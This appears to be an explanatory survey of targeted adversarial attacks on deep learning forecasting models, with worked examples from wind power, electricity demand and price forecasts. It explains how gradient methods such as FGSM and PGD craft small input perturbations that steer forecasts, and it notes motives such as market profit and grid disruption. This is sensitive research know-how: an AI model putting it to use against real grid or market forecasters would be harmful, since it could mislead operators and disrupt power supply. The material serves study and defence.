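# Targeted adversarial attacks on deep learning forecasting models

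## Forecasting models and adversarial inputs

A targeted adversarial attack on a forecasting model is a small, calculated change to the model's input data that makes the model produce a forecast the attacker has chosen. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates such an attack on a model that uses maps of predicted wind speed to forecast the power output of Germany's onshore wind turbines over the next eight hours. In the paper's example, the forecast from the unaltered maps closely followed the true output. The researchers then raised the wind speed in some map cells and lowered it in others, always by less than 0.5 metres per second, and the model forecast a rise in output close to a curve they had drawn up beforehand. The altered maps differ visibly from the originals, but most of the differences are inconspicuous.

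This experiment used recorded data. Heinrich and colleagues name two motives for a real attack, profiting on energy markets and disrupting the grid. They note that wind power models often use public weather data that an attacker could corrupt.

### What a forecaster takes in and puts out

A forecaster is a trained model that maps past observations, and sometimes other inputs, to predicted future values. The look-back window is the stretch of past data it receives, and the horizon is the set of future time steps it predicts. With C measured variables, L past steps and H future steps, it maps C × L numbers to C × H numbers. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) gives 96 to 720 steps as the typical horizon in long-term forecasting, with a look-back window of similar length. For hourly data, that horizon is four to thirty days.

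Many forecasting models also use external data. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists weather, holidays and economic indicators as common examples. The German wind model is an extreme case because it receives no past power output. It estimates a single value for each hour from five hourly wind maps of 100 by 85 cells, or 42,500 input values. An attacker would therefore alter the wind maps, which come from a third party's weather forecast.

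A forecasting model can predict every step of its horizon in a single pass, or it can use rollout, predicting one step at a time and feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. Most recent designs use a single pass. One reason is that, according to *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), the errors of a rollout accumulate geometrically as the horizon lengthens. The feedback also matters to an attacker, because a change that shifts the first predicted step alters the input for every later one. Heinrich and colleagues' second model, which makes forecasts for single wind farms, works this way, with its estimate for one hour feeding into its estimate for the next.

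A forecasting model may output a single value per step or a probability distribution. DeepAR, a widely used probabilistic forecaster, does the latter. As *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) describes it, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next step, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. Repeated random draws then yield many possible trajectories, and their spread at each step gives the prediction interval.

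Three kinds of neural network recur in the attack experiments, and Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years*, describe how each handles a series:

- A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time and carries a running summary forward; the LSTM and the GRU are versions with gates that control what the summary keeps.
- A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small set of weights along the series, or across a map, and so combines neighbouring values first.
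- A transformer computes how similar each time step is to every other and mixes their values accordingly.

Much simpler models, such as a single linear layer that computes each future value as a weighted sum of the past ones, are competitive with these on the standard benchmarks.

### How large a change is

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the input. For example, an attacker might change four hourly wind speeds by δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2) metres per second. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, and it is meaningful only with a stated norm, which is the rule for measuring the perturbation's size.

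| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries change | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3 |
| L∞ | largest single absolute change | 0.2 |

(L0 is a norm in name only, since doubling δ leaves it at 3.)

The norm determines which changes to the input count as small. Under an L∞ budget of 0.2, the attacker may shift every hour by up to 0.2. Under an L2 budget of 0.3, the attacker may shift one hour by the full 0.3 only if the others stay unchanged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, regard a single norm as too coarse for time series. They combine an L0 limit on the share of time steps the attacker may change with an L∞ limit on the change at each step. They test both targeted and untargeted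 attacks on general-purpose forecasters trained on data from many fields. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible.

Budgets usually come in standard deviations and not in metres per second or euros, because the models themselves work on standardised inputs. Before training, the developer subtracts from each variable its mean in the training data and divides by its standard deviation:

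z = (x − μ) / σ

Without standardisation, air pressure in pascals would outweigh wind speed in metres per second merely because its numbers are larger. Standardising also lets one perturbation budget cover variables with different units.

The German wind experiment used an L∞ budget of 0.15 on standardised wind speeds, so no value could move by more than 0.15 standard deviations, which Heinrich and colleagues translate as about 0.5 metres per second in either direction. They chose this limit because, on the power curve of the Enercon E-115, a common turbine, a change of that size should never alter output by more than 10 per cent of rated power. If an attack moves the forecast for the whole country by much more than a tenth of capacity, the change in wind speed cannot account for it.

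Many newer forecasting models standardise their input a second time, inside the model, using the mean and standard deviation of each look-back window, and then reverse the step on the output. Wang and colleagues explain that they do this because the level and spread of real series drift, so a recent window may look unlike anything in the training data. If an attacker adds the same constant to every value in the window, the normalised input does not change and the forecast shifts by that constant. To change the shape of the forecast, the attacker has to change the shape of the window.

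The same perturbation budget ε can allow changes of different sizes in different studies. Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window, not by its standard deviation. With their budget of 0.25, a window whose standard deviation is 2 can change by 1.0, or half a standard deviation, while a window whose standard deviation is 0.5 can change by only an eighth of a standard deviation.

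### When the attacker strikes, and with what access

Evasion means changing the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something false. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The wind power attack is evasion, since the researchers left the trained weights untouched. A falsified reading used for evasion could later poison a forecasting model, because operators store readings and may retrain the model on them.

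Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how changing each input value would raise or lower the output. A black-box attacker has neither and typically sends inputs to the model and records its forecasts. NIST also describes a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

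NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong and justifies them as a test against the worst case. The German result came from a white-box attack and should be read the same way. It shows that a perturbation under 0.5 metres per second can change the forecast in the way an attacker wants, but not whether an outsider could find that perturbation.

### How the attacks began with image classifiers

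Evasion is older than deep learning. NIST traces early instances to 1988, and in 2004 two groups showed that they could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. The modern line of work starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and their attack on image classifiers was targeted from the outset. Given an image x and a label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output that label:

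minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's error with respect to the label l. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they altered a set of correctly recognised pictures so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

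In tests on handwritten digits, the direction of a disturbance mattered far more than its size. An average distortion of 0.065 was enough to make one small network misclassify every digit, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, several times larger, caused errors on only 4.3 per cent. The altered digits also partly transferred to other models, and those made for this network misled a narrower network of the same type 20.3 per cent of the time. This partial transfer later became one route for black-box attacks.

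Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the altered images sat in rare pockets of the input space. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a plainer explanation: networks behave almost linearly, and in a linear model many tiny changes add up. Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, wᵀx. A perturbation η adds wᵀη to the output. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best choice is to move every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output then moves by

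ε · m · n.

The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes, but its effect on the output grows in proportion to n. In a hypothetical model where ε is 0.15 and every weight is 0.001 in size, an attacker with 100 inputs can shift the output by 0.015, too little to notice. With 42,500 inputs, the number in the German weather maps, the shift is about 6.4. Random noise has much less effect because its signs vary, so most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.03, roughly two hundred times smaller.

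Goodfellow and colleagues offered evidence that real networks are linear enough for this to work. They computed perturbations in a single step, treating the network as linear around the given image. These attacks were untargeted. When each pixel in images of handwritten digits could change by up to a quarter of its range, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent. The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation, though it does not show that linearity is the whole cause.

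The argument applies directly to a linear forecaster, without approximation. If the forecast is ŷ = Wx, a perturbation δ changes it by exactly Wδ. Raising the forecast for one future hour as much as possible is then the problem just described. Making the forecast match a chosen curve is harder, because the same δ has to move every hour of the horizon by the right amount, and the best change for one hour is seldom the best for the next. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the same obstacle in multiclass classifiers, where usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class.

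Researchers began applying these methods to forecasting some years later, at first without a target. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) used untargeted versions of two image-classification attacks against a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU that forecast Google's share price and a household's electricity use. On the household data, the stronger attack raised the forecast error by 21.7 to 25.9 per cent, with the CNN worst affected. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that the literature is still small compared with that on images. Heinrich and colleagues write that earlier attacks on deep forecasters were either untargeted or at most pushed the forecast in a favourable direction, and that their study was the first to let the attacker target a whole curve.

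## Stating the forecast the attacker wants

A targeted attack on an image classifier succeeds if the network outputs the chosen label, such as "ostrich", and fails otherwise. A forecasting model outputs numbers, so there is no class boundary to cross. If the attacker wants a forecast of 500 megawatts and the model outputs 493, the attack has neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed. An exact match across eight or 24 forecast steps practically never happens, so success is a matter of degree.

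Untargeted attacks also differ between classification and regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) observes that even the largest change in a classifier's output might not change the class. In regression, any change in the output changes the prediction, so the attacker makes the change as large as the perturbation budget allows.

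Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, put a boundary back by hand. They attacked models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from brain waves. For an input x, they looked for the nearest altered input x′ that raises the output g by at least a preset amount t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to g(x′) ≥ g(x) + t.

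With t = 0.2, close to 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded on outputs that averaged between 0.24 and 0.54, while random noise of similar size never did. The threshold makes the success rate easy to calculate, but a rise of 0.2 counts the same as a rise of 0.6. An attacker who needs a believable forecast, or a particular shape over several hours, has to specify more than a threshold.

### Three objectives

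Heinrich and colleagues replace the boundary with a loss function L, a formula for the distance between two curves, such as the mean squared error. Write f for the forecaster, x for its input, y for the true future values and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. An untargeted attack then solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S.

An attack that only maximizes error does not let the attacker choose how the forecast goes wrong, and the largest error may come from a forecast so odd that an operator discards it at once.

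A semi-targeted attack keeps this objective and adds conditions on the forecast:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S, subject to C(f(x + δ)) ≤ 0 for every condition C.

Conditions can also take the form C = 0. In the wind power experiments, the conditions were a lower and an upper bound on the forecast for each hour. Heinrich and colleagues tested four such bands, each a quarter of installed capacity wide, and penalized forecasts that fell outside the band being tested.

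A targeted attack drops the true future and measures the distance to the adversarial target, y_adv:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y_adv) over all δ in S.

Pushing a forecast up or down as far as possible counts as semi-targeted. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, did this to forecasts of Switzerland's electricity demand by altering only the model's temperature inputs. Their attacker minimises γ · f(x + δ), which contains no target value; γ = 1 lowers the forecast and γ = −1 raises it. Temperature changes of at most 1 degree Fahrenheit moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, against demand of 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts.

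Sometimes the attacker needs to specify only whether the forecast should rise or fall. If an electricity demand forecast is too low, for example, the grid operator schedules too few generators. In a ten-week simulation, an attack that lowered the forecast by changing temperatures by up to 4 degrees forced the operator to cut off some demand on 27 or 31 per cent of days, depending on how the attacker computed the changes.

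The three classes overlap. If the lower and upper bounds of a semi-targeted attack are equal at every step, the attack specifies one exact forecast. If an adversarial target is far beyond what the budget can achieve, the attack only moves the forecast in the target's direction.

The loss function also determines which forecasts count as close to the target. Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of 5 at each of four steps. One forecast misses every step by 1, and another hits three steps and misses the last by 2. Both have a total squared error of 4, so an attacker who minimises squared error has no preference between them. The second has the lower total absolute error, 2 against 4.

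Some steps may also matter more to the attacker than others. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) lets the attacker weight each step. In its example with natural gas prices, the attacker wants price spikes on the fifth and tenth days, so those days have a weight of 1 and the others 0.1.

### Ways of writing a target

The simplest target is a curve drawn by hand. Heinrich and colleagues used four such curves, in which wind power rises, falls, stays constant or zigzags. The first three represent realistic scenarios, and the zigzag tests how freely an attacker can shape the forecast. However, to match a fixed curve, the attack must change the forecast more on some days than on others. When the model already forecasts rising output, for example, its forecast is close to the rising target before the attack begins.

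Zhang and colleagues instead compute the target from the forecast that the model makes without any attack. If x̂(τ) is that forecast for future step τ, the target is

y(τ) = a · x̂(τ) + c(τ),

where a stretches or flips the curve and c(τ) is an offset that may vary over time. Four settings give four families of targets, here applied to a forecast of (10, 12, 14, 12):

| Family | Setting | Example | Resulting target |
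|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a > 0, c = 0 | a = 1.5 | (15, 18, 21, 18) |
| Flipping | a < 0, c = 0 | a = −1 | (−10, −12, −14, −12) |
| Drifting | a = 1, c(τ) = b · τ | b = 1 | (11, 14, 17, 16) |
| Local offset | a = 1, c ≠ 0 at chosen steps only | +5 at step 3 | (10, 12, 19, 12) |

A flip about zero suits standardised data, but it would turn a forecast of electricity demand negative. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, avoid this in their attack on electricity price forecasts by flipping each day's curve about its own mean, μ, and tripling the swings:

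y(τ) = μ − 3 · (x̂(τ) − μ).

This is the same transformation with a = −3 and c = 4μ. The forecast in the table has a mean of 12, so its mirrored target is (18, 12, 6, 12), with a trough where the peak was.

Their experiment is a good test of whether choosing a target is worth the extra effort, because they also ran an untargeted attack and measured the effect of both on a simulated factory's electricity bill. The attacks were white-box, and the forecaster was a convolutional network that predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market. The factory shifted its production into the hours forecast to be cheap. Over November 2024, the untargeted attack changed the price forecasts two to three times as much as the targeted mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factory more.

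The factory has to consume a fixed total over the day, so if every hourly price rises by the same amount, the cheapest schedule stays the same. The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole price curve in this way. The mirrored curve makes expensive hours look cheap, so the factory buys at the wrong time.

Without an attack, the most flexible version of the factory saved 8.3 per cent compared with running at a constant rate. The mirror attack eliminated this saving at a budget of half a standard deviation, while the untargeted attack left much of it intact. However, Kortmann and Cramer consider changes above 0.1 standard deviations easy to notice, and within that limit the factory kept about 90 per cent of its saving.

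Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, propose three other kinds of target. With y now standing for the model's own forecast, they are:

- Directional: y + α · |y|, with α = 1 for up and α = −1 for down.
- Amplitude: y, cut off at a threshold.
- Temporal: either of these, but only between two chosen times.

The attacks were tested on two LSTM networks, one for Google's opening share price and one for a household's hourly power use. Each network receives the last five time steps and predicts only the next value. The L∞ budgets ran from 0.01 to 1.5 on normalised data. Some of these budgets are large. The share prices in the test year lie roughly between 0.6 and 1.0 on the normalised scale, so a budget of 0.1 is about a quarter of their range.

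At that budget, the directional attack raised the whole share price forecast. An amplitude attack confined to days 100 to 150 held the forecast at the chosen threshold of 0.9 when it used repeated gradient steps. The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues pushed the forecast below the threshold, because one full-sized step is too large when the target is close to the original forecast.

By the definitions used here, the directional and amplitude attacks are closer to semi-targeted than to targeted. For a positive forecast, the upward target is twice the forecast and the downward target is zero. At the smaller budgets the forecast moves towards these values but does not reach them, so the formula in practice sets a direction. The amplitude target is a permitted range. Each network predicts a single step, so each attack has to change only one number. A "temporal" target across 50 days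 is therefore a series of separate attacks, which is much easier than changing 50 steps of one forecast with a single perturbation.

Govindarajulu and colleagues also argue that their targeted attacks are harder to detect than untargeted ones. They compared the distribution of forecast errors before and after each attack with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On the share prices at a budget of 0.1, with repeated gradient steps, the results were:

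| Attack | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.959 |
| Directional, upward | 0.676 |
| Amplitude | 0.113 |
| Amplitude, days 100 to 150 only | 0.044 |

The low values are partly due to the experiment's design. Attacking 50 of about 250 days leaves four fifths of the errors unchanged, so the statistic cannot rise much above 0.2, however crude the attack is. An operator also learns the errors only once the true values arrive, when the forecast may already have caused harm. The comparison shows that an attack with a modest target raises the statistic less than one aiming for maximum damage, but it does not show that the altered inputs would go unnoticed.

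### Why the target starts from the model's own forecast

Most of these recipes start from the model's forecast because the true future is unknown at the time of the attack. Kortmann and Cramer note that they can compute their mirrored curve without the true prices. Zhang and colleagues add that a target related to the original forecast is harder to recognise as false than an unrelated curve, and that researchers can change a or c to set the target's distance from the forecast and compare mild manipulations with severe ones.

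Untargeted and semi-targeted attacks also need a substitute for the true value y, which appears in their objectives. The usual choice is again the model's forecast, to which Kortmann and Cramer add a little random noise. Without the noise, the squared error between the forecast and its substitute would start at zero, as would its gradient, so the attacker would have no direction for the first step.

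Some experiments use targets that a real attacker could not compute. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked models of electricity use and share prices. The electricity target was 0.5 or 1.5 times the model's own expected value for the 18th hour ahead, which a real attacker could compute. For one of the share trading attacks, the target was the true future return reflected around an average. A real attacker would not know the future return, so the result describes a worst case for the trader.

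An attacker who builds the target from the model's forecast has to know what the model would have predicted, and any error in that prediction carries over to the target. If the model forecasts 10 when the true value will be 15, an attack that scales the forecast by 1.5 makes it correct.

### Which targets a linear forecaster can reach

Writing down a target does not make it attainable. For a linear forecaster, it is possible to work out exactly which forecasts an attacker can produce. Take a model with d inputs and a single output, ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker does best, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The largest possible shift is therefore

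ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Scaling down the same perturbation produces any smaller shift, so the attacker can reach any single-number target within ε‖w‖₁ of the original forecast.

The limit ε‖w‖₁ is their ε · m · n in another notation. It grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same, and a model with more inputs often gives each a smaller weight. A fairer comparison holds the L2 norm of the weights fixed, because that norm determines how strongly independent random errors in the inputs disturb the output. Suppose ‖w‖₂ = 1 and all d weights have equal size. Each weight is then 1/√d, the sum of their sizes is d · 1/√d = √d, and the largest shift is

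ε√d.

With ε = 0.15, an attacker can move the output by 0.42 in a model with 8 inputs and by about 31 in one with 42,500. Random errors would disturb both models equally. These figures assume equal weights, which is the best case for the attacker. If a model relies on only a few of its inputs, the others add little to the attack.

For a curve, one perturbation has to serve every step. Consider a forecaster with three inputs and two future steps:

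- first step: weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)
- second step: weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.4)

With ε = 0.5, the first step can move by up to 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and the second by up to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Either step alone could go up or down by 0.3.

Raising both by 0.3 is possible. The perturbation δ = (0.4, 0.467, 0.2) stays within the budget and gives

- first step: 0.04 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.30
- second step: 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.30

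The attacker cannot raise the first output by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.3, because the two shifts would have to differ by 0.6. The difference between the shifts depends only on the difference between the two rows of weights, which is (−0.1, 0, 0.2). By the rule for a single output, the shifts can differ by at most 0.5 × (0.1 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.15.

The attacker's best perturbation by squared error is δ = (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which raises the first step by 0.10 and lowers the second by 0.05. This reduces the root mean squared distance to the target by about a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.23. Reaching the target exactly would take a budget of about 2.14, whereas raising both steps by 0.3 would take only 0.43, a fifth as much.

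The two rows of weights are similar, so almost any perturbation moves both steps in the same direction. Shifting the level of the forecast therefore takes a smaller perturbation than reversing its slope. At longer horizons too, the attacker can move any weighted sum of the steps by at most ε times the L1 norm of the same weighted sum of the rows. A target is reachable exactly when it stays within the limit for every such sum.

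Even with an unlimited budget, an attacker may be unable to produce the target forecast if the model has fewer inputs than future steps. Alfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a rollout from two past days, in which each forecast is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value of the day before that. With 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the model forecasts 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. By changing Monday and Tuesday, an attacker can choose Wednesday and Thursday freely, but those two values then determine Friday. The target (1, 10, 10) is impossible because 1 on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday give 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 on Friday. Alfeld and colleagues define the attacker's "disappointment" as the distance from the target to the nearest forecast the model can produce.

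Their gas price example distinguishes this obstacle from the budget. The model forecasts ten days from the last five, and the attacker may only raise past values, by no more than 0.1 in total. An attacker who wanted two price spikes came very close to the best forecast the model could produce for that target. One who wanted two dips achieved only the second. The model could produce both, but the limits on the perturbation prevented the first.

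### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network has no fixed table of weights, but near a given input it behaves approximately like a linear model:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

The Jacobian J holds the gradient of every forecast step with respect to every input. For a small enough budget, J takes the place of the weights, and the same limits apply approximately. J changes with the input, so an attacker may be able to produce a rising forecast on one day but not on the next.

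For larger budgets, Jδ can overestimate the change in the output if the output flattens out, or underestimate it if the gradients grow along the way. If the L1 norm of an output's gradient never exceeds K anywhere within the budget, that output cannot move by more than εK. However, checking the gradient only at the original input does not reveal K, and a cautious estimate of K may be too large to rule anything out.

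A failed attack on a neural network also doesn't prove that the target is out of reach, because a gradient search can end at a poor perturbation when a better one exists. For a linear forecaster with squared error and an L∞ budget, standard software finds the best perturbation, so if that one misses the target, no perturbation within the budget can reach it.

The experiments fit the linear picture in two respects. Zhang and colleagues found it easier to change the overall shape of a forecast than a short segment of it, though they attribute this to the way their models smooth over neighbouring steps. The German wind model, with its tens of thousands of inputs, was also far easier to steer than the wind farm model, which receives one wind speed per hour. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, but the two models also differ in architecture, data and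 task, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of input size. The German model's weather maps also help the attacker to treat hours differently, because each hour's forecast draws on five hourly maps, and neighbouring hours share only four of them.

### Who made the first targeted attack

Two papers from 2023 make overly broad claims to be first. Govindarajulu and colleagues write that they introduced the "first notion" of targeted attacks on time series forecasting, and Heinrich and colleagues call their work "a first study" of targeted attacks on deep regression models.

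For forecasting in general, Alfeld and colleagues had seven years earlier described an attacker who pulls an entire forecast towards a chosen series. Their title uses the word "poisoning", but the attack is evasion because the trained model stays fixed. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, likewise force forecasts to follow a target trajectory, in nonlinear models as well as linear ones. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (October 2021) describes driving predictions towards a certain target as the aim of earlier attacks on forecasting systems.

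Dang-Nhu and colleagues defined a targeted attack on deep forecasters in March 2020. The models they attack output a probability distribution. The attacker chooses a statistic of that distribution, such as the expected value at one hour, and a target number t, then minimises the distance between the two within a perturbation budget. This is the targeted objective of Heinrich and colleagues applied to a single number. Govindarajulu and colleagues cite the paper and mention its attacks on electricity forecasts, but still claim to have introduced the first notion of targeted attacks on forecasting models.

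Two other early candidates do not meet the stricter definition. Chen, Tan and Zhang chose only the direction of the change. Meng and colleagues called their attack on a regression neural network targeted, but they required a minimum shift, not a particular value, and their models estimated a person's present state instead of forecasting.

Heinrich and colleagues have a better case if the claim concerns whole curves, since Dang-Nhu and colleagues targeted one number at a time, but there are precedents for whole curves too. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021) proposes an attack on a model of human interaction that replaces the model's entire output sequence with frames in an order the attacker chooses. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the objective of Dang-Nhu and colleagues with a list of target values instead of a single value. If that list has an entry for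 every future step, it describes a complete forecast curve.

Heinrich and colleagues added the division of attacks into untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted, and a test of hand-drawn curves on deep wind power models.

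## Computing the perturbation by gradient steps

An attacker who has settled on an objective still has to find the perturbation that achieves it. With a neural network, the usual guide is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L. It holds one number per input value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers use for training, computes all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network. For the mean squared error over H future steps,

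∇L = (2/H) · Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − y_adv),

where J is the table of sensitivities introduced above. The gradient for one input therefore adds up the current miss at every future step, weighted by how strongly the input affects that step.

### One full-sized step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits. It applies their rule for linear models with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights, so every input moves by the full ε:

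- untargeted: δ = ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))
- targeted: δ = −ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y_adv))

The gradient points towards higher loss. An untargeted attacker follows the gradient to move the forecast away from the true future, while a targeted attacker steps against it to bring the forecast closer to the adversarial target, which is why the targeted update has a minus sign.

FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so it changes an input that barely affects the forecast as much as one that dominates it. The linear forecaster from the previous section has weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the first future step and (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) for the second. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the forecast for both steps by 0.3 with a budget of 0.5. FGSM raises all three inputs by 0.5, which overshoots the target by raising the forecast by 0.50 and 0.45. The root mean squared distance to the target falls only from 0.30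 to 0.18, although a perturbation within the budget can reach the target exactly.

### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of small ones. In the targeted version that Heinrich and colleagues use against wind power forecasts, the attack starts from the unaltered input and repeats

x ← Clip(x − α · sign(∇L(f(x), y_adv))).

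In each round, the attack runs the forecaster on the current input, computes the gradient there and moves every value by the step size α. It then clips any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. Because the attack computes a new gradient each round, it can correct a step that went too far.

Kurakin and colleagues used a targeted attack because ImageNet, their image collection, has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Their target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. In tests on 50,000 images, FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, while the iterated targeted attack made it misclassify most images at budgets that were still relatively small. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a misclassification rate above 99 per cent for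 this attack.

Kurakin and colleagues called the iterated attack the basic iterative method (BIM). *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that it is equivalent to projected gradient descent (PGD) under an L∞ budget. "Projection" means returning to the allowed set, which under this norm amounts to clipping. Heinrich and colleagues call the attack on the wind power models PGD, but some authors reserve that name for the version with a random starting point, and by that usage the attack is BIM.

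The step size and number of steps together determine how much an input can change. The table compares these choices in four studies, including the attack on weather forecasting models in *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Budget ε | Steps | Step size α | Total travel ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 (of 255 brightness levels) | 20 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Mode and Hoque | 0.2 | 200 | 0.001 | 1 |
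| Heinrich and colleagues | 0.15 | 100 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Deng and colleagues | 2.5 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.005–0.0025 | 2 |

If the steps add up to exactly ε, an input reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. The last two studies set the step size to α = 2ε/T for T steps, so an input can reach the edge in half the steps, which leaves the other half for corrections. Heinrich and colleagues chose 100 steps because doubling the number did not make the attack more successful.

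More steps take more computing time. On one of the weather models, Deng and colleagues measured about 2 seconds for FGSM and 499 seconds for 500 steps of PGD.

### Random starts

A gradient search can stop at a poor perturbation, so many attackers run it from several random points within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting perturbations differed widely but raised the loss by nearly the same amount. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much better perturbations.

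Their evidence comes from untargeted attacks on image classifiers, and matching a chosen curve is a different problem. The evidence for neural forecasters is thinner. Heinrich and colleagues found in preliminary tests that random starts made no significant difference, and left them out. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that random starts help most attacks on classifiers, especially against models trained to resist attack. If the same holds for forecasters, a single run from the unaltered input could make a forecaster look more robust than it is.

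### A worked run

PGD with α = 0.1 does better than FGSM on the linear forecaster, but it never reaches the target of +0.3 on both forecast steps. At the start, both forecasts fall short by 0.3, and the gradients for the three inputs are (−0.09, −0.18, −0.30). All three are negative, so the first step raises each input by 0.1.

| Round | Change to each input | Shift of first step | Shift of second step | Distance to target |
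|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.021 |

After round 3, the first forecast step is on target and the second is 0.03 too low. The gradients have shrunk to (−0.006, −0.009, −0.012) but are still negative, so every input rises by another 0.1 and the forecast overshoots. The gradients then all turn positive, every input falls by 0.1, and the perturbation alternates between 0.4 and 0.3 indefinitely. An exact solution, such as (0.4, 0.467, 0.2), changes each input by a different amount, which sign steps cannot do while all gradients share a sign. Under the rule α = 2ε/T, a step size of 0.1 corresponds to ten rounds, and the run would end at 0.4, the worse of the two points. An attacker should therefore keep the best perturbation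 found rather than the last.

Clipping has no effect here because no input reaches 0.5. If the target were +0.6 on both steps, the inputs would reach 0.5 in round 5, and clipping would hold them there.

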